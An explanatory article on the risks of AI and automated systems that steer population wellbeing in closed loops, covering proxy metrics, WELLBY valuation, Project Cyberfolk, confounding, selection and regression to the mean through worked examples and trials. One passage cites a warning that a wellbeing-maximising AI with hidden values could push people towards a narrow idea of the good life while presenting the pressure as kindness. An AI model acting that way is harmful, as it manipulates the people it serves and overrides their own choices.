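# Risks of AI systems that intervene on population wellbeing in closed loops

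## What a closed-loop wellbeing system is

A closed-loop wellbeing system measures the wellbeing of a group of people, chooses interventions meant to improve it, observes the results and uses them to decide what to do next. The group may be the patients of a health programme, the users of an app or the residents of a city. Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes for them, and researchers usually measure it by asking about satisfaction, mood or sense of purpose. The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering, where the standard example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and measures the temperature again.

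Unlike a thermostat, which measures the temperature it controls, a wellbeing system can rarely measure wellbeing directly, because surveys are slow and expensive and many people do not answer them. Designers therefore have the system track correlates that are easier to measure, such as social contact, income or the number of health messages a person listens to. These tend to rise or fall with wellbeing, whether or not they cause it. Much of the risk arises because changing a correlate may leave wellbeing unchanged, and the system may press people harder if the correlate does not move. Oversight is also difficult, because appeals and audits developed around individual decisions by officials, while a loop makes thousands of small decisions and keeps revising how it makes them.

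No government runs a complete loop of this kind over a whole population, so evidence about real people has to come from partial cases. The nearest thing to a complete loop is a simulation. In *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, researchers at the software company Salesforce describe a program that uses reinforcement learning to design tax and pandemic policies for a simulated economy. It tries many policies and moves towards those that score well. The researchers call it a proof of concept and say that nobody should use the simulations to make or judge real policy.

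### Once round the loop

A hypothetical city council wants to reduce loneliness among the city's 20,000 residents over 70. It sets up a system that can text them about local events and offer them visits from volunteers, who can manage 300 visits a month.

The system first measures social contact by texting every resident one question each month: on how many days last week did you spend time with someone? The council wants to lower the share who answer "one" or "none". That share is the target metric, the number designers build the system to raise or lower. It already differs from loneliness, because some people who see hardly anyone are content and some who live in a full house are lonely.

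Next, a statistical model uses past answers, age and living arrangements to predict who will report little contact next month. A more useful model would estimate how much a visit would change each person's answer. A recent widow who needs only one introduction to a lunch club may benefit more from a visit than the most isolated man in the city, who may turn every visitor away.

The system then chooses what to do for each resident. It ranks residents by expected improvement, puts the top 300 on the visiting list and picks a message for everyone else. Next it acts, which means the texts go out and volunteers visit the people on the list. A month later it observes the new answers and updates. If more people went out after texts about lunch clubs than after texts about exercise classes, it sends more of the lunch club texts. The next round then starts with a population that the previous round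 has changed.

*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such methods for public agencies, describes this process in general terms. At each time step *t*, an agency faces *N* cases with known features and can act on only *m* of them, usually far fewer than *N* (here, 300 visits among 20,000 people). A policy is the rule that picks the *m* cases. Each action brings a reward, the measured result that the system tries to increase. In many public settings the agency learns the reward only by acting, as when a tax office has to do an audit to find out how much it would recover.

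When rewards are hidden, a city that visits only the people it already expects to help never learns about the rest. It can find out by visiting other people too, but if it does this often, some of those visits will be wasted. Computer scientists call the first use of a visit exploitation and the second exploration. A bandit algorithm divides effort between them by trying several options, learning from the results and giving more people the options that seem to work.

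Designers also have to settle how far ahead the system looks. In the bandit setting that Henderson and colleagues describe, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible step by step. Reinforcement learning adds up future rewards as well, shrinking each later one by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ at 0.9 and monthly steps, a gain that arrives in a year counts for about 28% as much as the same gain today. With γ at 0, the city's system would choose whichever text gets people out of the house this month and give no weight to a friendship that a visit might lead to later. The setting would affect what every resident receives, though none of them would see it.

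### Telling whether the visits worked

Suppose the council notices that residents who attend lunch clubs report less loneliness, so attendance and loneliness are negatively correlated. The clubs may be reducing loneliness, but poor health could produce the same pattern, since it keeps people at home and also makes them lonely. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects two things and makes one wrongly seem to cause the other. If health explains most of the pattern, getting more people to attend will reduce loneliness by less than the gap between attendees and other residents. A lever is a correlate that changes wellbeing when someone deliberately changes it, and a correlation alone cannot show which correlates are levers.

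Comparing people before and after a visit can also overstate the visit's effect. For example, a system might find 1,000 residents in January who report almost no contact, offer all of them a visit, and see 400 of them report more contact in April. Some would have improved anyway, because the weather got better or because January had been an unusually bad month. A system that selects people at a low point will keep having this problem, because they tend to drift back towards their own average.

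A randomised trial addresses this problem. The council offers visits to 500 of the 1,000 people, chosen at random, and uses the other 500 as a control group, whose results show what would have happened without the visits. Suppose 200 people in the first group and 150 in the control group report more contact in April. The visits then account for roughly 50 of the 200 improvements. Without a control group, the software would record all 200 as successes and schedule more visits as a result. A closed loop can therefore overestimate the effect of its intervention every month, even if it is prompt and fully automatic.

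### What closes a loop

In an open loop, results do not change the system's decisions unless a person steps in. A council that posts the same leaflet every January runs an open loop. So does a council that trains a prediction model once and never feeds the results back into it, however sophisticated the model is.

Closed-loop systems also differ in what feedback can change. The city's visiting list could change every month as residents' answers change, while the ranking rule stays as the council wrote it. Or the software could revise the rule itself. The council can read a fixed rule and work out how it will rank residents next year, which is much harder if the software can revise the rule.

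A person can carry out the last steps instead of software. For example, a town hall might display the monthly answers on a dashboard. An official sees one district turn red, moves volunteers there and checks again a month later. The dashboard is open loop on its own, but the official's response closes the loop. This kind of loop is slow and handles districts more easily than individuals. The official can ask why a number moved or decide that it doesn't matter, but officials can also focus on improving a number as narrowly as any program.

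### Project Cyberfolk

The most famous plan for a national loop of this kind dates from the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile had brought in Stafford Beer, a British specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. His main task was Project Cybersyn, a system for managing nationalised industry. The historian Eden Medina tells its full history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Factories sent production figures by telex to a single mainframe computer, where a program called Cyberstride searched them for unusual changes. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) records that one of the indicators was "social unease", which the engineers measured by the share of workers absent on a given day. Absence may well rise with discontent, but it also rises when workers are ill with influenza.

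Beer wanted to ask people more directly. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* describes a handwritten report in which he explained how to build "algedonic meters", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, to show how happy Chileans were with their government at any moment. He called the scheme Project Cyberfolk. Evgeny Morozov, in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* reproduces, describes a living-room dial that people could turn from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. A representative sample of households would have had one, and could have turned it while a politician spoke on television. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Beer believed that a government with such a signal would answer public demands quickly instead of suppressing dissent.

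Engineers built a handful of prototype meters for Cyberfolk, according to the online notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022), but the scheme never came close to working. It is also unclear how the signals would have travelled from homes to the government. Morozov writes that they would have used the existing television networks, whereas Medina notes that Beer wrote little about it. A military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973. Because Cyberfolk never operated, it offers no evidence about how a national contentment dial affects a country.

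The design is still instructive because its target metric was approval of the government, which can differ from wellbeing. A person can enjoy a speech and still be miserable at home. A government that watched the total could have raised it with better policies or better television, and both would have moved the dial in the same way.

Cybersyn got further, but people had to close the loop. Cyberstride's output showed either that all was normal or that something was wrong at a particular plant, and managers and officials then had to find the remedy. According to *Project Cybersyn*, if the government had survived and finished the system as planned, Chile would have had a pioneering dashboard, which can help decision-makers if it measures the right things and they have some power to act. The version that ran fell short of that. Results came back too long after the measurements for the program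 to catch problems early, which was its purpose. The screens in the famous control room showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand. The telex network was useful during a national strike in October 1972, when the government used it to direct the trucks it still controlled, but this did not require cybernetics.

Beer had built in one protection for local autonomy. A warning was supposed to go to the affected factory first, and reach higher officials only if the factory failed to fix the problem in time. In practice, the staff told the factory, the central telex room and the project's director simultaneously, without waiting for the factory to respond. Medina also quotes Beer's wider fear that if others took the invention apart and used the pieces differently, the pieces could become "instruments of oppression". During 1973, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited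 him to build similar systems for them.

### The case for building them

Without a closed loop, people seldom make a careful judgement about each person's needs. The invented city would probably use a waiting list, which serves residents who telephone the council. The loneliest residents are less likely to call, but a system that asks everyone a question might find some of them.

Governments also already run informal loops. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has too few inspectors for the sites it regulates and might choose among them by random sampling or by a mix of intuition and habit. Once an agency writes the rule down and logs its results, auditors can look for bias in it, and engineers can trace a bad decision to its cause and correct it, which is harder to do when inspectors choose by habit.

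Their best argument is that a system that makes some of its choices at random produces evidence as it runs. Officials deciding whether to adopt an algorithm can otherwise only guess at its effects before launch, and an assessment after launch may come too late for the people it harmed. Henderson and colleagues compare such a system to adaptive clinical trials, in which doctors shift patients away from a treatment as its results disappoint, so that fewer people receive something useless. If visits did nothing for residents with severe hearing loss, the city could find out within months and try something else, whereas an ordinary programme might spend its whole budget before anyone evaluated it. But while the software can move people from visits to texts, it cannot assess whether the council should close the programme and spend the money on buses.

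Henderson and colleagues qualify their own proposal by warning of an "advertisement fallacy", the belief that methods which work for online advertising will work unchanged in public services. An advertiser learns within seconds whether someone clicked, and clicks are mostly what the advertiser wants. Public agencies pursue several goals at once and often wait months for results, which arrive in batches and contain errors. Henderson and colleagues say the benefits won't matter unless researchers solve these problems and agencies deal with the harms. They give reasons to try such systems but report hardly any measured gains so far, so the case for these systems rests on how particular ones have performed.

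### The real cases

Most of the evidence comes from eight cases, none of which contains the whole loop with wellbeing itself as the target. The table shows which parts of the loop each case has.

| Case | What it measures | Does it predict? | What it chooses | Does it observe results? | What updates | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal health calls, India | Listening to recorded health messages | Yes | Which mothers get a call from a health worker | Yes, as later listening | The call list, by software; the model, when staff retrain it | Yes |
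| Job help, Jordan | Employment | Yes | Which form of help a jobseeker gets | Yes | The odds of each form of help, by software, during an experiment | Yes, a bandit algorithm |
| Facebook's feed | Clicks, comments and other reactions | Yes | Which posts people see first | Yes | The ranking, by software | Yes |
| Chatbots trained on user ratings | Ratings of answers | Yes | How the chatbot answers | Yes | The model, in training rounds that staff start | Yes |
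| Welfare fraud scoring | Benefit and household records | Yes | Whom officials investigate | Partly | The model, if staff retrain it | In some places |
| Nudge units | Responses to letters and reminders | Rarely | Which wording or default people get | Yes, often by randomised trial | Policy, by officials | Rarely |
| Chinese city scores | Conduct on an official list | No | Points, rewards and penalties | Partly, as later conduct | The score, by fixed rules; the rules, by officials | Mostly no |
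| Robodebt, Australia | Income records | No | Who receives a welfare debt notice | Hardly | Nothing, until people intervened | No |

Several of these systems are not AI as the term is now used. The Chinese city schemes are mostly lists of rules with points attached, and Robodebt applied a simple averaging formula to people's incomes and was close to an open loop. They are included because they show what happens to people when an automated system acts on them, which depends less on how sophisticated the software is than on what it can do to them and whether they can object. Nudge units, the government teams that test small changes in how officials present choices, rely on civil servants to close the loop. Facebook's feed has the most complete automatic loop of the eight, and it uses engagement as its feedback signal.

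## How wellbeing is measured, and what the measures miss

Surveys are too slow to give a system the constant feedback that Facebook's feed gets from engagement. But researchers still treat people's answers to questions about their lives as the standard, and judge faster measures by how closely they match those answers.

### What the surveys ask

The UK's Office for National Statistics has asked the public four such questions since April 2011. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a manual for officials who estimate the value of policies, lists them. People rate, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday.

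Life satisfaction is a judgement about a whole life, ratings of yesterday's happiness and anxiety are reports of mood, and the "worthwhile" question is about purpose. The answers can differ, as when a new parent reports a wretched day but a strong sense of purpose. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text*, asked 2,644 American Facebook users about three kinds of wellbeing. Happiness had a correlation of 0.71 with meaning, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but only 0.19 with "psychological richness", the sense that one's life is varied and interesting. A council that surveyed only happiness could therefore judge fairly well who finds life meaningful, but would learn very little about who finds it dull.

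### The WELLBY

British officials can turn life satisfaction into a unit for comparing policies. A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a change of one point on the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Suppose the invented city visits 300 residents, and their life satisfaction rises by 0.2 points more than a control group's for six months:

300 people × 0.2 points × 0.5 years = 30 WELLBYs

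HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. That makes the visits worth £390,000, with a range of £300,000 to £480,000. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low figure for a WELLBY roughly matches the value the government already places on a year of life in good health, and the high figure comes from research on what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction.

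The trouble for a closed loop is how long it takes to detect a gain of 0.2. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group as

*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) and δ is the effect the trial should detect. If σ is 2 points and δ is 0.2, each group needs about 1,600 people. With 300 visits a month the city would take more than five months to fill the visited group, before it waited for any results. HM Treasury advises officials to place almost no confidence in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions with noisy measures, and a text about a lunch club is a fairly trivial intervention. A system that updates every month therefore can't steer by WELLBYs, and its designers will look for something quicker.

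### Signals fast enough to steer by

The economist Talita Greyling argues for quicker signals of wellbeing in a panel discussion, *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025). She writes that data from social media and internet searches are available in real time and cost less than surveys.

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared the language of more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with 1.73 million survey answers across 1,208 US counties. Its best models, trained on the counties' own survey results, produced estimates that correlated with those results at between 0.51 and 0.64. The estimates therefore accounted for between 26% and 41% of the variation between counties (the square of the correlation).

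Simpler methods did much worse. Two popular word lists, which score a text by the pleasantness of its words, tended to give higher scores to counties where people were less satisfied with their lives (the correlations were −0.21 and −0.27). Much of the error came from a few very common words, such as "lol", "love" and "good", which people in poorer and less happy counties wrote more often. A government that used such a list to decide where to send help would have tended to send it to counties where people were more satisfied.

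The better models may largely be detecting differences in income, which an agency can look up without analyzing tweets. A county's life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with an index of its income and education, and most of the links between language and wellbeing shrank when Jaidka and colleagues controlled for both. These correlations also compare different places, whereas a closed loop requires detecting whether one place improved after an intervention. A model that can distinguish counties with high and low life satisfaction may still miss a gain of a tenth of a point.

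Accuracy falls sharply for individuals. When Jaidka and colleagues tried similar methods on 2,321 Facebook users, the correlations stayed below 0.25. Bonner and colleagues reached 0.27 for happiness and 0.29 for meaning. A model using only age, gender, income and education reached 0.23 and 0.26, and adding the language of people's posts brought no statistically significant gain for either. Other teams report higher correlations. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017) found 0.36 for life satisfaction in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, and *Sensing Psychological Well-being Using Social Media Language* reports 0.49 to 0.54 on a broader set of scales among 1,427 people.

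Suppose the city used a model with a correlation of 0.27 to find its unhappiest residents and visited the 10% with the lowest predicted scores. If both the predictions and the true scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of the people visited would be among the unhappiest tenth, compared with 10% if the city chose residents at random. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the share only to about a third. Averaging over thousands of people cancels much of this error, so predictions based on posts can be fairly accurate for a county as a whole but inaccurate for individual residents.

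Other signals are harder to interpret. Phone records contain the times of calls and the numbers people dial, but a shrinking circle of contacts may mean isolation or a switch to a messaging app. App use is also ambiguous. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2023) compared the spread of Facebook with the wellbeing of 946,798 people and found that greater adoption was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction.

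Administrative records cover people who never post online. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) argue in *Optimising for Flourishing* that organisations should combine these records with surveys, because surveys alone are too slow and costly to track the effects of AI. They also warn that sickness absence or the use of support services can rise either because conditions have worsened or because people have better access to help. Project Cybersyn's engineers faced a similar ambiguity when they counted absent workers as a sign of social unease.

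A chatbot has richer data, because people tell it about their day. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, propose AI systems that would infer what is troubling a person and offer a tailored intervention. They concede that people's expressions don't always show what they feel, since people hide their feelings to fit social norms or avoid judgement. They also say that current models often fail to identify the cause of an emotion. A system that detects sadness but not its cause cannot tell whether the person needs company or help with the rent.

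### How answers mislead

Even a prompt and complete survey would have faults, and a fast signal inherits them when engineers train it on survey answers. One is that people use scales differently. A person's answer can be written roughly as

answer = *a* + *b* × wellbeing

where *a* is how high the person tends to score in general and *b* is how much of the scale they use. Suppose two residents benefit equally from a visit. The first uses the whole scale and moves from 5 to 7, while the second avoids extremes and moves from 5 to 6. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes *a* but not *b*, so software that sends visits wherever answers rise most will favour the first resident. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies usually assume away this difference. They treat a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 7 to 8, and a one-point change as worth the same to everyone.

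The target metric counts only the people who are in the data. Suppose 10,000 of the city's 20,000 older residents answer the monthly text, and 2,000 of them, or 20%, report little or no contact. If 500 of those 2,000 get tired of the texts and stop answering, the share falls to 1,500 out of 9,500, or about 16%. The metric has improved by about four points, although nobody has had more contact with anyone.

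Switching to digital data changes who is missing. Bonner and colleagues recruited only full-time workers with at least 500 words of posts, which excludes most of the people a loneliness programme is for. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups. When Jaidka and colleagues did this for Twitter users, who were younger and more urban than the country as a whole, their correlations changed by no more than 0.10. But weighting assumes that people who post resemble people of the same age and income who don't, which may not be true of the loneliest people. Digital data also underrepresent some countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared language models' predictions with survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models systematically misjudged life satisfaction in countries with little presence online, because their training text came mostly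 from richer countries.

A third fault is that people come to terms with bad conditions, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, describes how people can stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing the change. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people who have long been deprived learn to expect little and may say they are content. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, in which almost half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were a badly deprived group. Sen concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of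 basic capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

A serious objection to this is that someone who loses the use of their legs and becomes happy again has not made a mistake, and an official who discounts their answer claims to know their life better than they do. The disagreement is about whether wellbeing consists only of how people feel about their lives or also of what they are able to do. In the invented city, the answer would affect who gets a visit. A widow who gave up expecting company years ago might score 7, and software that ranked residents by satisfaction would give her lower priority than a sociable man who scores 5 in a bad month.

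Finally, a programme can change how people answer without changing how they live. A resident who likes her volunteer may give an 8 out of politeness, or because she fears that a lower score would end the visits. Scores can also fall when a programme helps people. Nussbaum describes badly nourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, in India, who complained little until a government programme taught them what they could demand. They then became more discontented and began to press officials for clean water and electricity, so software that tracked satisfaction would have recorded the programme as a failure.

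A control group does not solve this problem, because only the people in the programme have a reason to answer differently. HM Treasury recommends collecting observable facts alongside people's own reports. The city could check whether residents who report a better life also leave the house more often. It could also have an independent organisation ask the questions.

### A higher average and a worse-off tenth

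Even if every answer is accurate, adding up WELLBYs creates another problem, because small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few. What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the classical utilitarian method that allows this, which counts every person equally and gives every point on the scale the same value.

Suppose the city replaces home visits with an app that lists local events. Of its 20,000 older residents, 18,000 can use the app and get out more. The other 2,000, who are housebound and started with the lowest scores, lose their visitors.

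| Group | People | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Change in WELLBYs over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off tenth | 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2,000 |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 7.0 | 7.2 | +3,600 |
| All residents | 20,000 | 6.60 | 6.68 | +1,600 |

At £13,000 each, the net gain of 1,600 WELLBYs is worth £20.8 million a year. A system that tracked the average would keep the app and might look for more changes like it.

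Whether the app passes depends on how the city combines the scores. The app would fail if the city gave a point for the worst-off tenth more than 1.8 times the weight of a point for anyone else. It would also fail if the city used a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them and so penalises very low ones. If everyone in each group is assumed to have that group's average score, the geometric mean falls from 6.43 to 6.33.

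HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's current guide to appraising spending, does include weights in favour of poorer people. It multiplies a change in a group's income by

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

so that an extra pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group on half the national median. This formula applies to money. If the city borrowed the same weight of 2.5 for its housebound residents' satisfaction, their loss would count as 5,000 WELLBYs and outweigh the gain of 3,600. Software can apply either rule without difficulty, but it cannot settle which one is fair.

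### Whether to have a single number

A single number for wellbeing makes it possible to compare policies in a common unit. Its supporters argue that governments already trade one good against another, and do it badly when they count only money. In LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, the researcher David Frayman says that current analysis captures only some of the non-monetary effects of policy and that a broader approach would make spending more rational. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records an MP arguing in June that expensive projects often add little to wellbeing while much cheaper ones can have a dramatic effect.

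HM Treasury accepts the unit but tells officials that a single summary metric "is not enough" to judge value for money, and that they should also consider risk, who gains and loses, and benefits that nobody can price. An official can read the number and then consider these other factors. Software that chooses among thousands of options gives no weight to anything its designers leave out of the target, unless someone builds in a similar second step. Using a single measure as a target can also make it less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

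Proposals from 2026 extend this argument to AI. Ruan and colleagues object that a WELLBY can hide a decline in one part of life behind a gain in another. They would score physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, combine the scores into a total *F*, and divide the change in *F* by the resources spent, *C*:

return on flourishing = (*F* after − *F* before) / *C*

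They add conditions that a good total cannot override. No dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no group that the project substantially affects may suffer an unacceptable loss. In their hypothetical example, a company uses AI to raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The project would not automatically pass, and the company would have to redesign it. The second condition would probably also stop the invented city's app, if somebody had listed housebound residents as a group.

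The proposal has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. It has not been tested in a trial, and the paper has no data from which to set the weights. The formula as written makes only a before-and-after comparison, although the paper says elsewhere that evaluators should estimate what would have happened without the project. The paper is also inconsistent about automation. It insists that the return on flourishing is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward, yet it proposes adding *F* to the quantity that AI systems maximise and giving it more weight as economies become richer.

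Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI that helps people flourish, but they had warned earlier in the year against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They say a system with hidden values could push people towards a narrow idea of the good life and present the pressure as kindness. They would let people and communities choose the goals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly suggest that chatbots offer an optional mode that pursues a user's long-term wellbeing and that the user can overrule.

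People disagree about what a measure of wellbeing should contain. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a project to test how AI affects people, holds that no definitive list of human outcomes is attainable. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) takes its standard from Christianity. Another benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues cite with approval, includes faith among the things it scores language models on, and the 28 models in its first test did particularly poorly on faith. Religious users might consider that a more serious failing than secular users would.

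Letting each person choose their own idea of a good life works best when the system serves one person at a time. A chatbot can follow a different idea with each user. The invented city has 300 visits a month for 20,000 people. A visit that goes to the resident with the lowest satisfaction cannot also go to the one with the fewest friends, so somebody has to choose one ranking for everyone, including residents who would have chosen differently.

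## From correlation to lever: does changing a correlate change wellbeing?

Whichever residents the city prioritizes, a visit helps them only if company itself improves wellbeing, as well as being correlated with it. Arranging company for people can have a far smaller effect than you would expect from the city's data.

### Observing and intervening

Statisticians write the average wellbeing of people who happen to have a given amount of social contact as

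E[W | X = x]

where W is wellbeing, X is contact, and E[… | X = x] means "the average among people whose contact is x". The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised a second notation for what happens when someone sets the amount of contact from outside:

E[W | do(X = x)]

Survey data give E[W | X = x] directly, but a council deciding whether to send visitors needs E[W | do(X = x)]. That is the average wellbeing if everyone were given contact level x, whatever they would have had otherwise.

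A small invented example shows how far they can differ. Let U be a resident's health, which the council doesn't record, and let e be everything else that affects how much company they have, such as living near family. U and e are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that

X = U + e

W = 0.1X + U

Healthier people get out more, and health also improves their lives directly. An extra unit of contact raises wellbeing by only 0.1. An analyst who sees X and W and fits a straight line will find a slope of

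Cov(X, W) / Var(X) = (0.1 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6

The variance of X is 2 because U and e contribute 1 each. The effect of contact contributes 0.1 × 2 to the covariance, and health, which raises both quantities, contributes the remaining 1. The slope is 0.6 because a resident with one more unit of contact than average is, on average, half a unit healthier, which adds 0.5 to the true effect of 0.1. When a volunteer supplies the contact, the resident doesn't also become healthier, so the council would get a sixth of the improvement it expected.

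Contact is still an excellent predictor of wellbeing here, with a correlation of 0.77, higher than any of the social media models achieved. More data would not expose the problem either, because a survey of a million residents would only estimate the misleading 0.6 more precisely.

The usual remedy is to control for health by comparing equally healthy people. With a perfect measure of U, the analyst would recover the true effect of 0.1. But suppose the council has only a rough measure, equal to U plus an independent error of variance 1. If these quantities follow bell curves, the best guess of a resident's health is a third of the sum of their contact and the rough measure. The estimated effect of contact then falls only to 0.1 + 1/3, or about 0.43, which is more than four times the true effect.

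Wellbeing can also affect the correlate. Suppose contact (X) has no effect on wellbeing (W), but happier people go out more, so that X = W + e, where W and e are independent and each has variance 1. Regressing wellbeing on contact then gives a slope of 0.5, even though changing contact would not change wellbeing.

Our World in Data's review *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) describes a study that followed 12,672 British teenagers between 2009 and 2016. Heavier use of social media predicted small falls in life satisfaction, but falling life satisfaction also predicted heavier use. In an experiment, four economists recruited 2,753 American Facebook users and randomly chose half of them to leave the site for four weeks. Happiness rose by 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 7. The economists concluded that the effects were far smaller than they would have estimated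 from correlations. A system that persuaded people to spend less time on Facebook might therefore do some good, but much less than its designers would have predicted from correlations.

Selection, where people decide for themselves whether to take part in something, has a similar result. Suppose the lunch clubs have no effect, wellbeing is simply U, and residents join whenever U + e is above zero. Healthier residents are then more likely to join. With bell curves again, members will score 1.13 standard deviations higher than non-members, which is more than two points on the life-satisfaction scale if its standard deviation is 2. Any such gap has two parts:

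observed gap = effect on members + gap that would have existed anyway

In this example the whole gap would have existed anyway, and inviting residents at random would have exposed that.

### The same workforce, analysed twice

Researchers rarely have both a conventional comparison and a randomised one for the same people. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, reports both from the University of Illinois. American workplace wellness programmes cover more than 50 million workers and aim to improve health and wellbeing while reducing medical costs. Most earlier studies of these programmes had compared employees who took part with those who didn't.

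In 2016 the researchers recruited 4,834 university employees and randomly offered 3,300 of them a two-year programme, with the other 1,534 as a control group. The programme began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, followed by activities such as classes on managing chronic disease. Employees could attend during paid time and earn rewards for finishing each stage. Of those who received the offer, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

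The researchers then estimated the effect of taking part in two ways. First, like earlier studies, they compared participants with non-participants, using only people who had received the offer. Second, they compared everyone who had received the offer with the control group, and scaled up the difference to allow for those who didn't take part. Both sets of estimates in the table control for earlier spending, habits and other characteristics.

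| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $104 lower | $52 higher |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 2.2 more | 0.8 more |
| Share who ran in a local race | 2.4 points higher | 1.1 points lower |
| Share who left their job | 6.3 points lower | 2.3 points lower |

None of the randomised estimates in the table differs reliably from zero, including the $52 rise in spending. That estimate is still precise enough to rule out the $104 saving with 99% confidence. An employer who relied on the conventional comparison would have believed that the programme cut medical spending by nearly a fifth.

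In the 13 months before the study, the employees who joined had spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who stayed out, and they were more likely to have run in a local race. The controls helped only a little, reducing the estimated saving from $137 to $104. The researchers had far more information about each person than a city is likely to have about an isolated pensioner, so it isn't safe to assume that a wellbeing system can correct for such differences by controlling for everything in its database.

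In the first year, the programme clearly changed only two of 42 outcomes. More employees said they had ever had a health screening, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. Jones and colleagues found no improvement in self-reported health, happiness at work or the other measures of productivity and behaviour. Results were similar up to 30 months after the start. A system set to maximise screenings would have recorded a success and offered larger rewards to raise the number further. Those rewards would have gone disproportionately to people who were already healthier, and less often to the lowest-paid quarter of staff, who were less likely to complete the screening.

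This was one programme at one university, and the results don't exclude benefits for a smaller group of employees. But Jones and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals ruled out 84% of 112 earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work. They suspect that selection and journals' tendency to publish favourable results explain some of the difference. That tendency could also affect a wellbeing system trained on published studies.

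### People who were going to improve anyway

A system can also go wrong by comparing the people it helped only with their earlier selves. In Camden, one of the poorest cities in the United States, a group of healthcare providers called the Camden Coalition used daily hospital data to find patients who were admitted unusually often, a practice that became known as hotspotting. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited the patients after they left hospital, took them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. A 2011 article in the *New Yorker* made the programme famous, and federal money helped other cities copy it before anyone had run a randomised trial.

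The Coalition agreed to a trial, which Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues ran with 800 patients and reported in *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020). All were in hospital when they enrolled, had been admitted at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions. Half received the programme, including an average of 7.6 home visits, and half usual care.

Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The programme had looked successful to the people running it. In STAT's *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'* (2020), the trial team recalls that patients in the programme went to hospital about 40% less in the six months after it began. The control group improved by about the same amount.

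Much of that improvement follows from the entry rules. The trial accepted only patients who had been admitted in the six months before enrolment, so the share with an admission started at 100% and could not rise. In the six months after enrolment, 62% were admitted, which a before-and-after comparison counts as a drop of 38 percentage points. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used a period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the starting point, the same patients' chance of admission had risen by 29 points.

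The statistical name for this drift back towards the average is regression to the mean. If two readings have the same average and spread, and they are roughly bell-shaped, then

expected second reading = ρ × first reading

where both readings are in standard deviations from the average and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the invented city's monthly wellbeing readings have a correlation of 0.5, and it selects residents who score 2 standard deviations below average. Next month they will on average be at 0.5 × −2, or 1 below average, even if nobody helps them. Some of their low scores came from lasting trouble and some from a bad month, and the bad month doesn't usually repeat itself.

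On a life-satisfaction scale with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, these residents would go from 3 to 5. If the council visited them in between and assumed the gain would last a year, it would value each useless visit at £26,000, using the Treasury's figure of £13,000 per WELLBY. With a steadier measure, where the correlation between the two measurements is 0.8, the same people would rise by only 0.4 standard deviations.

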